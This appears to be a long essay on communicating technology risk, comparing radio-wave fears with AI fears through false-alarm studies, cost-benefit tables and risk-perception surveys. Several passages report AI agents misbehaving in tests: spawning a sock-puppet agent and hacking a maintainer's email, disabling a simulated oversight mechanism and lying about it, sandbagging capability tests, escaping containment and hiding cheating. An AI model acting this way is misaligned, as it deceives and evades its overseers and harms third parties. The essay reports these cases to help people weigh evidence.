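People who call AI dangerous may mean that fraudsters already use it, or that it could end human civilisation. These claims need different evidence, so a communicator has to separate them before grading the evidence for either. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a good place to start. More than 100 experts helped to prepare it, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, and it covers evidence published before December 2025.

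Some harms from AI are already documented. Criminals use AI for scams, blackmail and fake sexual images, and criminal groups and state-backed hackers use it in cyberattacks. In at least one attack, people intervened only at the critical decisions. But Bengio and colleagues say that systematic data on AI-made scams and fake images are scarce, and that it is uncertain whether AI has increased the overall scale and severity of cyberattacks. It is therefore accurate to say that criminals use AI to break into computers, but showing that AI has caused a wave of cybercrime would require a comparison like the one epidemiologists make between exposed and unexposed people.

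Other claims rest on what AI systems have done in tests. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, reports a lecture in which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a test from this year by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, to complete its task. When a maintainer got in the way, the agent created a second agent to pose as an ordinary user and vouch for the code, and it broke into the maintainer's email. Field calls this a real-world example but does not make clear whether the maintainer was a real person or part of the test. Anyone who repeats the story should first find out whether a real person's email was hacked.

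Tests like this resemble the rat experiments because both use extreme conditions to find out what is possible. In one older experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs", and it disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what it had done. Like a dose 75 times the public limit, that instruction can reveal a hazard but gives little idea of how often the behaviour would occur in ordinary use. Unlike rats, however, leading models now often recognise that they are being tested, and some have scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities when researchers told them that a high score would bring restrictions. A clean test result is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an AI model than a clean animal study is for radio waves.

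Claims that AI will escape human control are forecasts. In the same lectures, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. No experiment today can settle whether he is right. A communicator can report who makes the forecast and why, which equally qualified people disagree, and whether test results so far are moving in the direction it implies.

A claim can also move from one category to another within months. In February 2026, a group chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause a loss of control. In September, Bengio told the UN Security Council that agents built by leading companies had recently escaped their containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide cheating, according to his published text, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. These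 incidents don't amount to a takeover, but anyone who quotes the February assessment in December as a description of current systems understates the risk.

### What the two disputes have in common

AI shares most of the features that made radio waves hard to talk about. People can't see electromagnetic fields, and nobody can tell what an AI model will do by looking inside it. Both technologies spread fast. A resident cannot refuse a mast on the next building, and someone who never uses a chatbot can still receive an AI-written scam or lose work to AI. Bengio and colleagues cite a study of one online job platform where writers' monthly earnings fell by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Private companies run both technologies and hold much of the information that outsiders would need to judge them. The public can also see experts disagree about both.

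These similarities affect how people interpret a statement and whether they believe the speaker, so lessons that depend on them should also apply to AI. An AI company that pays for safety research faces the same suspicion that phone companies faced, and will be criticised just as much if it pays for none. Readers who mistake "possibly carcinogenic" for a measure of danger are likely to misread "high-risk AI system" in the same way.

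Scientists who disagree about phones mostly disagree about what existing data show, whereas much of the disagreement about AI is about the future. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who fears human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects far slower change, both served as senior advisers on the 2026 assessment. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement over loss of control to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. More data of the kind scientists already have could narrow the phone dispute considerably and still leave much of the AI dispute open.

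### Where the comparison breaks down

Engineers can report the field near a mast as a percentage of a limit, and that limit is based on a known way that fields cause harm. AI has no unit of exposure and no agreed level at which harm begins. Bengio and colleagues say it is still difficult to assess when a model is likely enough to undermine control that safeguards should be mandatory. "The model passed our safety tests" may sound like "the mast is within the limits", but it is a much less well-supported claim.

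Radio waves also stay the same while scientists study them. The American rat project took about ten years, and its results still applied to the physics of phones when it finished. The length of task that AI agents can handle has doubled about every seven months since 2019, according to Bengio and colleagues. At that rate it more than triples in a year, so a ten-year study of one AI model would describe an obsolete system by the time it finished.

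The worst outcomes also differ in size. If phones do cause glioma, they probably cause a few extra cases a year in every 100,000 heavy callers, who could then change how they hold their phones. With AI, some experts take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction, and they define "loss of control" as extremely hard or impossible to reverse. In July, the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that it may be too late to act by the time the evidence is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

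Warnings about AI also come from different people than warnings about electromagnetic fields did. Phone companies and utilities reassured the public, while the alarm came mostly from residents, journalists and dissenting scientists. Christiano once led research at OpenAI on making AI pursue the goals people intend, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). Hinton thinks one in ten is not an unreasonable estimate of the chance that humanity dies out, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Bengio told the Security Council that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks. The warnings could still be wrong, since researchers can misjudge their own field and a company may not mind if people think its product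 is immensely powerful. But people who learned from disputes over power lines to expect companies to play down a danger will find that this expectation doesn't fit AI very well.

### The charge of choosing a false alarm

Using radio waves as the model for AI biases the comparison toward the conclusion that fears about AI are exaggerated, because the alarm over radio waves was probably false, at least for brain cancer in ordinary users. Starting with asbestos, whose dangers proved real, would bias it the other way.

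The European Environment Agency, an EU body, has collected cases like asbestos in two volumes, most recently *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The 2001 volume covered asbestos, the halocarbons that damaged the ozone layer, sulphur dioxide, and BSE ("mad cow disease"). In each case somebody gave a credible warning and the authorities acted late. These cases show that officials can ignore correct warnings, but not how often they do, because the editors chose cases that had gone wrong. The 2013 volume includes a case study on mobile phones, according to slides from CHE (2013), an American environmental health network. A reader looking for a comparison for AI that year could have picked phones as an example of a warning that officials were ignoring.

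Hansen and Tickner tried to count false alarms more systematically in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their contribution to the 2013 volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to find cases in which somebody had accused regulators of overreacting, and found 88. They checked each case against scientific reviews, preferring international reviews to national ones. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if regulators had acted against the suspected risk and later evidence had shown with at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk was not there.

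| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted on the alarm | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would have increased another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Real false alarm | 4 | Swine flu vaccination, 1976 |

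The other three real false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow food irradiation, and the planting of extra maize in 1971 to guard against a crop disease. Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are rare compared with ignored dangers, and that fear of them is a poor reason to avoid taking precautions.

That conclusion puts too much weight on the count. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected to the count's first version, from 2007, because its criteria could label a risk "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. Among other things, he says, it treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values and ambiguous statistical links as known causes. If so, the method was bound to find few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner grant that other researchers might classify some cases differently, but they stand by their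 main finding.

In an article published by Cambridge Network, the Scientific Alliance, a critic of precautionary regulation, objected that the definition of a false alarm covers only alarms that regulators acted on. The article wrongly lists the MMR scare among the undecided cases, but its objection is fair, and it matters more to communicators than to regulators. The scare led parents in Britain to refuse a safe vaccine, but because no regulator restricted the vaccine, the definition excludes this notorious false alarm.

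Even a perfect version of the count could not be used to estimate how likely a new warning is to be right, because it starts from alarms that critics had already called false. To get a base rate, somebody would have to list every warning when it was made and follow them all. Of the 32 cases Hansen and Tickner considered settled as either real or false, 4 were false. If all 32 undecided cases also proved false, the total would be 36 out of 64. A range from an eighth to more than half is too wide to help predict what will happen with AI. Radio waves and asbestos are worth studying for what officials and the public did under uncertainty, but neither can be used to calculate the probability that a warning about AI is correct.

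### When is a warning worth acting on?

Officials usually have to act before they know who is right. The simplest rule is to compare the cost of acting with the average loss from doing nothing. If a harm has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*, that average loss is *p* × *L*. An action that would prevent the harm at a cost *C* is worth taking when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, which is the same as *p* being greater than *C*/*L*.

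The swine flu case shows how this works. In January 1976 soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new strain of flu related to the one that killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. According to Hansen and Tickner, the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a loss of that size, it was worth $135 million as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 2% to 3.5%. Experts had reason to think the chance was much higher, because a major epidemic had followed every previous appearance of a new strain.

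The pandemic never came, and the press accused the government of incompetence. But the decision was reasonable given what people knew in March 1976.

The same calculation gives very different results for a small, bounded harm and a huge one. The phone figures in the table below assume a 10% chance that the 40% increase in glioma among the heaviest callers is real. If it is, it would cause about 300 extra cases a year among ten million heavy callers. Each case is valued at $5 million. The AI figures put the loss from a catastrophe at $1,000 trillion, or eight or nine years of world output. All the numbers except the 300 cases are invented for illustration.

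| Action | Probability of harm | Loss | Share of the loss prevented | Average saving | Cost | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise heavy callers to use a headset | 10% | $1.5 billion a year | 20% | $30 million | $5 million | Yes |
| Rebuild phones and networks | 10% | $1.5 billion a year | 100% | $150 million | $2 billion | No |
| Require outside tests of the strongest AI systems | 1% | $1,000 trillion | 1% | $100 billion | $10 billion | Yes |
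| The same tests | 0.01% | $1,000 trillion | 1% | $1 billion | $10 billion | No |
| Pause AI development for a year | 1% | $1,000 trillion | 10% | $1 trillion | $5 trillion | No |
| The same pause | 10% | $1,000 trillion | 10% | $10 trillion | $5 trillion | Yes |

Weighing the probability and size of a possible loss gives fairly stable answers for phones, because studies limit how large both can be. For AI, the answers depend almost entirely on a probability that nobody can measure. If the loss is large enough, even a tiny probability will justify almost any expense, including spending to prevent catastrophes that somebody has merely imagined. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. A pause in one country might let a less careful developer elsewhere take the lead, and the calculation has to include any chance that this would cause the same catastrophe.

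The rule also assumes that the action itself does no harm. By mid-December 1976 doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, and six of the patients had died. The disease was clearly more common among vaccinated people, and the government stopped the vaccination programme. Lawsuits and settlements roughly doubled the programme's cost to the federal government.

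There are sometimes options between acting and doing nothing. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, point out that real problems are seldom as clear-cut as a calculation that sorts substances into dangerous and safe. In 1976 one adviser suggested making the swine flu vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, but the committee never properly discussed this. The equivalent for AI would be to agree in advance which test results would trigger a restriction, and to have the restriction ready. That is less burdensome than restricting AI now and faster than starting from nothing, but it helps only if the tests reveal the danger in time, and some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use.

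Officials deciding whether to warn the public should consider how much credibility a false alarm would lose them. If they ignore this, warning about nearly everything will seem justified. Suppose a danger has a 5% chance of being real, and a warning would save 100 lives if it is. On average, the warning saves five lives. Suppose also that a false alarm would make a tenth of the audience stop listening, and that a later warning about something else would otherwise save 200 lives. The false alarm would then lead to 20 more deaths, and since it is 95% likely, the average loss is 19 lives. The official would do better to publish the evidence without sounding an alarm. If the first danger threatened a million lives, however, the warning would save 50,000 on average, and the lost credibility would hardly matter. Officials can also lose credibility by staying quiet or by reassuring people too much,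 as the power-line dispute showed.

### How large the risk from AI is

Christiano's position is alarming but more precise than much of the coverage suggests. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and a person trying to stop them would be as powerless as one trying to stop the US military. He thinks the chance of this within three years is "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. He hopes governments will slow it down, but thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even then. His reasoning begins with training, where developers reward models for answers that score well rather than for wanting what people want, and he thinks models are learning to game the scoring.

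Semafor describes Christiano as someone who had long expected AI to develop gradually and safely. Because he changed his mind, his warning deserves more attention than one from someone who has always been alarmed, although it is still one person's judgement. The subtitle of Wells's article, "AI will probably kill most of us", leaves out the warning's conditions. In the opening lecture, Christiano called it "reasonably likely" that many people would die if a takeover happened. If that means 60%, and the chance of a takeover is 50%, the chance of mass death within three years is about 30%. That is terrifying, but too low to justify "probably". If no takeover has happened by November 2029, many people will call the warning a false alarm, even though Christiano himself put the chance of that outcome at about 50%.

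In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) also consider AI transformative, but expect the pace of transformation to depend on how quickly people and organisations change. Hospitals, courts and companies take years to reorganise around a new tool, however capable it is. Kapoor and colleagues want a wide range of defences, including aligning AI with human goals, and regard society's resilience as the most neglected.

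Much of the disagreement with Christiano is about whether AI systems will have to wait for people to give them access. If they will, slow institutions are a real protection. That argument will weaken if it becomes common outside tests for agents to take access without permission, for example by breaking into a maintainer's email, and strengthen if companies can reliably confine their agents.

According to Bengio and colleagues, experts disagree widely about a catastrophic loss of control. Some find it implausible because they expect that AI will never become capable enough, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think it likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad it would be.

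A communicator can say something useful without deciding who is right. With the invented figures above, outside testing is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 0.1%, and a one-year pause is worth its cost if it is above 5%. Christiano's estimate would justify both. Someone who puts the probability at 1% should support the tests and oppose the pause. The case for resilience does not depend on the probability of a takeover, because better-protected power grids and computer networks would also help against the attacks that criminals are already making.

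## Finding out what people fear: dread and unfamiliarity

Communicators need to find out what people fear, and why, before writing to them. A resident who fears cancer learns little from an explanation of exposure limits meant to prevent heating, and someone afraid of losing a job to AI may not care whether a model can escape its developers. Psychologists have measured such fears since the 1970s, and have used much the same methods for power lines, phone masts and AI.

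### Rating hazards on scales

Engineers often measure a risk by the number of deaths or illnesses they expect from it. The psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein suspected that most people have more than this in mind when they call something dangerous. Their technique for finding out, the psychometric method, works like this:

1. Researchers list many hazards, from bicycles to nuclear reactors.
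2. Participants rate each hazard from 1 to 7 on several scales, such as how soon the harm appears, how well science understands it, how much control people have over it, and how much they dread it.
3. The researchers average the answers, so that each hazard has one number per scale.
4. They check which scales rise and fall together. Hazards that people dread, for example, also tend to strike them as deadly.
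5. They use factor analysis, a statistical technique, to combine each bundle of related scales into a single score.

A hazard's dread score is roughly *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₉*z*₉, where *z*₁ to *z*₉ are its ratings on nine scales, each measured as a distance from the average hazard. The weights *w* are large for the scales associated with dread and close to zero for the rest. A second set of weights gives the unfamiliarity score, and a third factor often reflects how many people are exposed.

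*Power-Line Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields* (1985), by Morgan, Slovic and colleagues, plots hazards by how dreaded and how unfamiliar they are. Bicycles and lawn mowers are neither dreaded nor unfamiliar, handguns are dreaded but familiar, and the fields from electric blankets are unfamiliar but not dreaded. The fields from large power lines are both dreaded and unfamiliar.

A hazard's place on the map is strongly correlated with how much regulation people want. When something goes wrong with a dreaded, unfamiliar technology, people also tend to conclude that the danger is greater than they thought and that nobody has it under control. So a report that an AI agent broke into somebody's email could alarm people far more than the damage alone would justify.

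A high dread score doesn't show that people are wrong. They may dread something because it really is catastrophic and hard to control. Psychologists measure dread partly by asking whether people can control a hazard, and leading researchers disagree about whether people can control AI.

### Why one neighbour worries and another does not

The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg objected that averaging the answers removes the disagreement between people before the analysis begins. Suppose everyone rates nuclear reactors 6 for dread and bicycles 2, and the average ratings for risk are also 6 and 2. Dread then appears to explain perceived risk perfectly. But half the participants may have rated the risk of reactors 7 and the other half 5, and dread cannot explain that difference, because they all gave reactors the same dread score. The method is good at explaining why reactors frighten people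 more than bicycles do, but a communicator at a public meeting about a new mast needs to know why one neighbour is frightened and another isn't.

In *Factors Affecting Risk Perception of Electromagnetic Waves From 5G Network Base Stations*, Koh, Choi and colleagues (2020) analysed the individual answers of 3,393 Korean adults. The average risk rating for 5G masts was 6.84 out of 10, almost the same as for mobile phones (6.85) and well below power lines (7.94) and smoking (8.50). Eight of the psychometric scales, combined with gender, age, income, knowledge, perceived exposure and other characteristics, explained about a third of the differences between people's ratings.

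Of the scales, concern for future generations had the strongest link to perceived risk. Each extra point went with 0.24 more points of perceived risk, compared with 0.07 for dread, and familiarity made no measurable difference. People who did better on a 13-question quiz about electromagnetic fields gave slightly higher risk ratings. The quiz was hard, though, and five correct answers were enough to put someone in the "high knowledge" group. Only 2.7% of the people invited responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

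Some of the remaining differences probably come from a person's general outlook. Siegrist, Earle and colleagues (2005), in *Perception of Mobile Phone and Base Station Risks*, interviewed 1,015 Swiss people by telephone about nine sources of electromagnetic fields. Respondents rated high-voltage lines as the riskiest, above handsets and masts. People who believed that most chemicals cause cancer worried more about fields, and people who trusted the regulators worried less. People who believed they lived near a mast did not differ significantly from others in how risky they thought masts were.

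The two factors are less stable than the map suggests. *Public health crisis as a stress test* applied nine standard scales to COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. For two of these four, the scales for lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a third factor. Researchers who study AI should therefore check which scales correlate before combining them into a "dread" score.

### What happened when people read about fields

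Officials often hope that information will calm people. Morgan and colleagues tested this with well-educated people they expected to be opinion leaders. They wrote to 300 Carnegie Mellon University alumni and received 116 completed questionnaires. The alumni first rated 16 hazards without knowing which ones interested the researchers. They thought fields were among the least risky, and 48% put electric blankets last while 19% put power lines last. They sealed these answers in an envelope, read a text about fields and health, and then rated power lines and electric blankets again.

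They became somewhat more concerned. Their average dread rating for power lines rose by 1.2 points on the 7-point scale. They also rated the risk as 1.4 points less well understood by science and were more certain that it was real. The ratings for electric blankets moved in the same direction.

The text had three versions, including one that didn't mention cancer or birth defects and one that left out the explanation of what fields are and how power-line fields compare with others. All three raised concern. The researchers found no convincing difference between them, but with about 40 readers per version they could easily have missed a real one. No comparison group rated the hazards twice without reading anything in between, so some of the increase may have come from answering the same questions again.

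Scientists in the 1980s didn't know whether the fields were harmful, so a reader who came away thinking that science understood them poorly had understood the text. The alumni also kept the risk in proportion. Even after reading the text, most wanted only modest controls on power lines and little or no regulation of electric blankets.

The researchers also described two ways in which fields might affect the body, by stimulating the nerves around hairs on the skin or by acting on molecules at the surface of cells, and explained that either could lead to the effects scientists had observed. About 62% said the cell mechanism would worry them more, but nobody said this of the hairs. One description of how something works can frighten people more than another, even when the consequences are the same. People who write about AI face a similar choice when they decide whether to say that a model "lied"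 or "gave a false answer".

MacGregor, Slovic and Morgan (1994), in *Perception of Risks From Electromagnetic Fields*, later tested a brochure that explained the risks from a scientific perspective. Participants rated various hazards before and after reading it, and also answered detailed questions about how fields might cause harm. Particular parts of the text strongly influenced what they believed about those causes. The detailed questions may explain why this study found an effect of content that the earlier one had missed. Communicators who test a draft should therefore ask readers what they now think causes the harm, as well as how worried they are.

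### When the question creates the worry

In a 2010 European survey, 46% of people said they were fairly or very concerned about the health risks of electromagnetic fields. Wiedemann, Freudenstein and colleagues (2017), in *RF EMF Risk Perception Revisited*, doubted that so many people worried about the fields in daily life. In 2014 they surveyed people in seven European countries and asked how concerned they were and how often they thought about the subject. Of the 1,809 people in the analysis, 776 were fairly or very concerned. Only 228 of those 776, or about one in eight of everyone in the analysis, thought about the subject often or very often.

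These 228 people were also more inclined to think that even a tiny exposure could do harm, and more likely to see a mast near someone's home as a moral issue. Telling them that the mast's field is far below the limit will probably not help much, because they don't accept that a low dose is safe. The figure of 228 depends on the researchers' decision to count people who "sometimes" thought about fields as not enduringly concerned.

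In an Irish study, *Public Perceptions of Electromagnetic Fields and Environmental Health Risks*, Timmons, Papadopoulos and Lunn (2024) first asked 800 adults to list anything in the environment that could affect their health. Only 2.7% mentioned electromagnetic fields, while 60% mentioned outdoor air quality. The participants then rated seven real hazards and, as a check, one the researchers had made up, "airborne chrolium".

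| Average rating out of 7 | How bad exposure would be | General worry |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon monoxide | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Airborne chrolium (invented) | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Electromagnetic fields | 4.2 | 4.3 |

People worried slightly more about a substance that doesn't exist than about electromagnetic fields. They seem to give an unfamiliar hazard a middling score as a precaution. This is reasonable, but it means a score of 4 out of 7 is not good evidence of real concern. When asked how often they thought or talked about fields, people gave an average answer of only about 2 out of 7. Of the four ratings, only this one predicted whether people did anything to reduce their exposure. Fewer than one in ten did, mostly by using their phones less or keeping them further away.

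Survey researchers can also overstate the public's mistakes. Timmons and colleagues report that 60% wrongly believed exposure in cities was above the suggested limits. But the question was whether levels in busy urban areas were far below the limits. Only 14% answered "false", and the other 46% said it depended on the area. Someone who said it depended may have thought a few places came close to the limit, which is wrong but much less alarming.

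A low level of everyday worry also doesn't show that people will accept whatever is built. Most people rarely think about house fires, but they would object if the council closed the fire station. Researchers call hazards that people worry about only when something prompts them "switching risks". A survey question or a letter announcing a mast next door can be the prompt. To predict how residents will react to the letter, a communicator has to ask people who have just received one.

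### What people believe about exposure

People judge the risk of a field partly by how much of it they think reaches them. Link, Grellier and colleagues (2026), in *A Ten-Country Study on Public Perceptions of 5G EMF Emissions*, showed drawings of everyday situations to 10,358 people in ten European countries in late 2023. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how exposed the person in each drawing was. The drawings within each set differed mainly in one respect, so comparisons within a set are more reliable than comparisons between sets.

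| Situations compared | Average ratings | Were people right? |
|---|---|---|
| Call with the phone at the ear or with a headset | 6.4 and 5.1 | Yes, distance matters greatly |
| Four people nearby using phones or one | 5.0 and 3.8 | Broadly yes |
| Three 5G antennas or one | 6.2 and 5.2 | Not reliably; it depends on their power and direction |
| Video call over 5G or 4G | 5.5 and 5.1 | Not in general; 5G may even lower exposure in some situations |
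| Uploading or downloading | 5.0 and 5.1 | No, a phone transmits more when it uploads |

People rated the phone at the ear highest of any situation. So people who know little physics can still judge correctly when a simple rule, such as "closer means stronger", applies. They had no such rule for uploading, and they did badly. For 5G they seem to have used a misleading rule, perhaps that faster or newer technology means more radiation. Even in Serbia, where 5G had not yet been introduced, people thought it exposed them more than 4G did. On average, people in all ten countries expected 5G to increase exposure, although Link and colleagues cite emerging evidence that overall levels have changed little over the past decade.

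The Irish results look less encouraging. When asked what contributed most to the average person's exposure, 40% of respondents chose masts and 37% correctly chose handsets. The wording may account for much of the difference, since the Irish question required people to compare two sources, while Link and colleagues mostly varied one source at a time. People can know that a phone exposes them more when it is closer and still assume that a mast on a roof exposes them more than any phone.

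Ratings show that someone holds a belief but rarely show how it fits with the person's other beliefs. Morgan, Fischhoff and others developed the mental models interview to find this out. Researchers first ask specialists how exposure arises and what effects it has, and draw the answers as a diagram of causes. They then interview lay people, starting with an open prompt such as "Tell me about phone masts and health", and ask follow-up questions about whatever the person brings up. Comparing the answers with the diagram shows them what people don't know, what they have wrong, and what they care about that the specialists left out. Finally, they give a questionnaire to more people to find out how common each belief is.

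Teams in Switzerland and the Netherlands interviewed people about fields in this way. Wiedemann and colleagues cite both studies as finding that lay people commonly believe they are less exposed when masts are further away. This is usually wrong for someone who uses a phone, because the phone transmits more strongly when the connection is poor. But the belief makes sense if one thinks that only the mast transmits and that the phone just receives, like a radio. If that is how people picture it, a leaflet has to explain that the phone transmits too, because information about the mast's strength won't correct the mistake.

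Link and colleagues also describe earlier interviews in which they showed people pictures. Participants were unsure whether several distant phones exposed them more than one nearby phone did, a doubt that a questionnaire writer might not have thought to ask about. Interviews are slow and usually involve few people, so they cannot show how common a doubt is among the public. They are most useful before researchers write a survey.

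### Where AI falls on the map

AI is harder to place on the map than a power line because people don't treat it as one thing. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people tend to support AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis and to distrust AI that replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. An average rating for "AI" may therefore not match anyone's opinion of a particular use. Hardly any of the studies had asked about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can, so we can learn little from them about how people see the systems that worry Christiano and Hinton.

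People typically see AI as new and feel they have little control over it, according to Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), who draw on earlier studies in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*. Eileen Yam, who directs research on science and society at the Pew Research Center, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that Americans will use AI for daily chores but fear that it is fundamentally uncontrollable and will wear away human abilities. These views would put AI in the same part of the map as power lines.

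People worry less about the catastrophes that some experts warn of than about harms such as job loss. Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs* reports that job loss was the most common fear, at 64%. *Anthropic 5.2万人调查大曝光！美国人对AI已达成共识* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that 56% feared people would become unable to think without AI and 52% feared misinformation. Far more people worried about others using AI for crime, surveillance and terrorism than about AI acting on its own.

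Present harms also worried people more than extinction did in three online experiments by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi with over 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. DIZH, a Zurich research initiative, reports that participants stayed concerned about job losses and discrimination even after reading dramatic warnings that AI threatened humanity. This weakens the objection that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes.

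But the Irish study is a reason to be careful with the 64%. Anthropic's respondents rated a list of 20 possible harms, and some people who had never thought about AI and jobs may have expressed worry because the question suggested it. Adding an invented harm to the list would show how large this effect is. Comparisons also help. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that AI ranks low when people rank it against other issues. They argue that warnings of extinction have not mobilised the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't connect the warnings to their own lives.

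This doesn't show that people think the danger of a takeover is small, since many may never have considered it. A low worry score for an unfamiliar catastrophe is as hard to interpret as a middling score for airborne chrolium.

### Does familiarity lower concern?

Familiar technologies often seem safer. In Switzerland, frequent mobile phone users saw lower risks and greater benefits than people who seldom used their phones. The Carnegie Mellon alumni who had lived near a large power line were slightly less willing to pay for weaker fields. Neither finding shows that familiarity calms people, because people who fear phones will use them less and those who fear power lines will try not to live near them.

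Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people less worried either. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports open-ended interviews with Claude users in 159 countries, in which the same people often expressed both hope and alarm. One Israeli lawyer used AI to review contracts and feared losing the ability to read without it. Since an AI system conducted the interviews and all the participants already used Claude, the study misses people who avoid AI out of fear, which makes the participants' alarm more striking.

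This may be because using an AI model every day shows people what it can do, including which parts of their job it does well. A person can use a phone for twenty years without learning whether its radio waves cause cancer. Experience with AI could therefore make some users more worried and reassure others who find that it makes silly mistakes.

Usefulness may matter more than dread or unfamiliarity. *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* (Dolan, 2025) describes research in which perceived usefulness shaped people's opinions of AI more strongly than fears about harm did. This could explain why people keep using a technology that frightens them, much as phone users did. High usage is therefore not good evidence that the public is unworried.

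### Different people, different worries

Rafe and colleagues used a statistical technique to group 5,255 American adults by their pattern of answers to nine questions about AI from a Pew survey. This produced four groups, which the researchers named "Concerned Pragmatists" (42.8%), "Extreme Alarm" (29.1%), "Moderate Skeptics" (17.5%) and "AI Ambivalent" (10.6%). Different questions could have divided people differently. Still, a message written for the average American would suit the alarmed 29% badly.

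People who were more concerned about AI also thought road dangers such as speeding and drunk driving were more serious. This resembles the Swiss finding about people who feared chemicals. Some people seem to worry more about hazards in general, and rebutting a particular claim about AI won't change that.

Earlier surveys that Rafe and colleagues cite found more concern about AI among women, older people, conservatives and people with less formal education. Women were also more concerned about electromagnetic fields in the Korean and seven-country surveys. In Anthropic's survey of the public, however, fear of job losses rose with education. Perhaps university graduates are reasonably comfortable with AI in general but expect it to be good at their work. A communicator who knows only that educated people are less worried about AI would misjudge an audience of accountants.

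### What Anthropic's staff and the public expect

A person's worry about AI also depends on how capable they expect it to become. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, asked Anthropic's staff and the American public mostly the same questions. The survey covered 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the results. Both groups held similar views about what AI could do at the time but had very different expectations for 2030.

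| By 2030 | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery | 39% | 91% |
| Expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work | 5% of workers | Over half |

The staff know more about how quickly the models are improving, but they also chose to work for a company whose success depends on that improvement. Both facts could raise their expectations, and the survey cannot separate their effects. It also measured what people expected of AI, not how dangerous they thought it would be, and someone who expects a Nobel-level discovery may look forward to it.

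In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the relationship was about equally strong. So the groups seem to disagree less about what powerful AI would do to jobs than about how soon it will arrive. Telling the public that automation could raise unemployment probably adds little, since people who expect the automation already expect this. Evidence of what AI systems can do, and how fast this is changing, might be more useful.

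The same survey suggests that some people are calm about AI because they think powerful AI would be safe, and others because they doubt that anyone will build it soon. Both groups could give the same answer to "How worried are you about AI?", so a survey should ask what people expect AI to be able to do before it asks what they fear. The first group needs to hear about the evidence on powerful AI's dangers, while the second needs to hear first about how quickly AI is improving.

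## Finding out whom people trust, and choosing who speaks

Few residents can check a claim that the field from a nearby mast is 5% of the exposure limit, so they have to decide whether to believe whoever made it. People who hear a company call its AI model safe, or a scientist call it deadly, face the same choice. Once communicators know what an audience fears, they need to know which speakers it believes, and why.

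### Trust and confidence

People may believe a speaker for two reasons, which Siegrist, Earle and Gutscher (2003), in *Test of a trust and confidence model in the applied context*, call trust and confidence. People trust a speaker when they judge that the speaker shares their values and would act as they would. They have confidence in a speaker who has performed well in the past. An engineer who has measured thousands of masts correctly has earned confidence, but residents may not trust someone whose employer profits from the mast. They may instead trust a neighbour who campaigns against masts but has never measured one.

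The three psychologists tested this model in a 2002 telephone survey of 1,313 Swiss people. They used structural equation modelling, which involves drawing a diagram of which attitudes influence which, estimating the strength of all the links together, and checking how well the diagram reproduces the correlations in the answers. Both trust and confidence affected people's willingness to cooperate, for example by accepting fields in their neighbourhood. Siegrist and colleagues report a very good fit, but only after minor modifications, and adjusting a model to the data usually improves its fit.

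If they are right, better measurements will do little to reassure someone who thinks the company would hide a bad result, because that person doubts the company's values and the measurements show only its competence.

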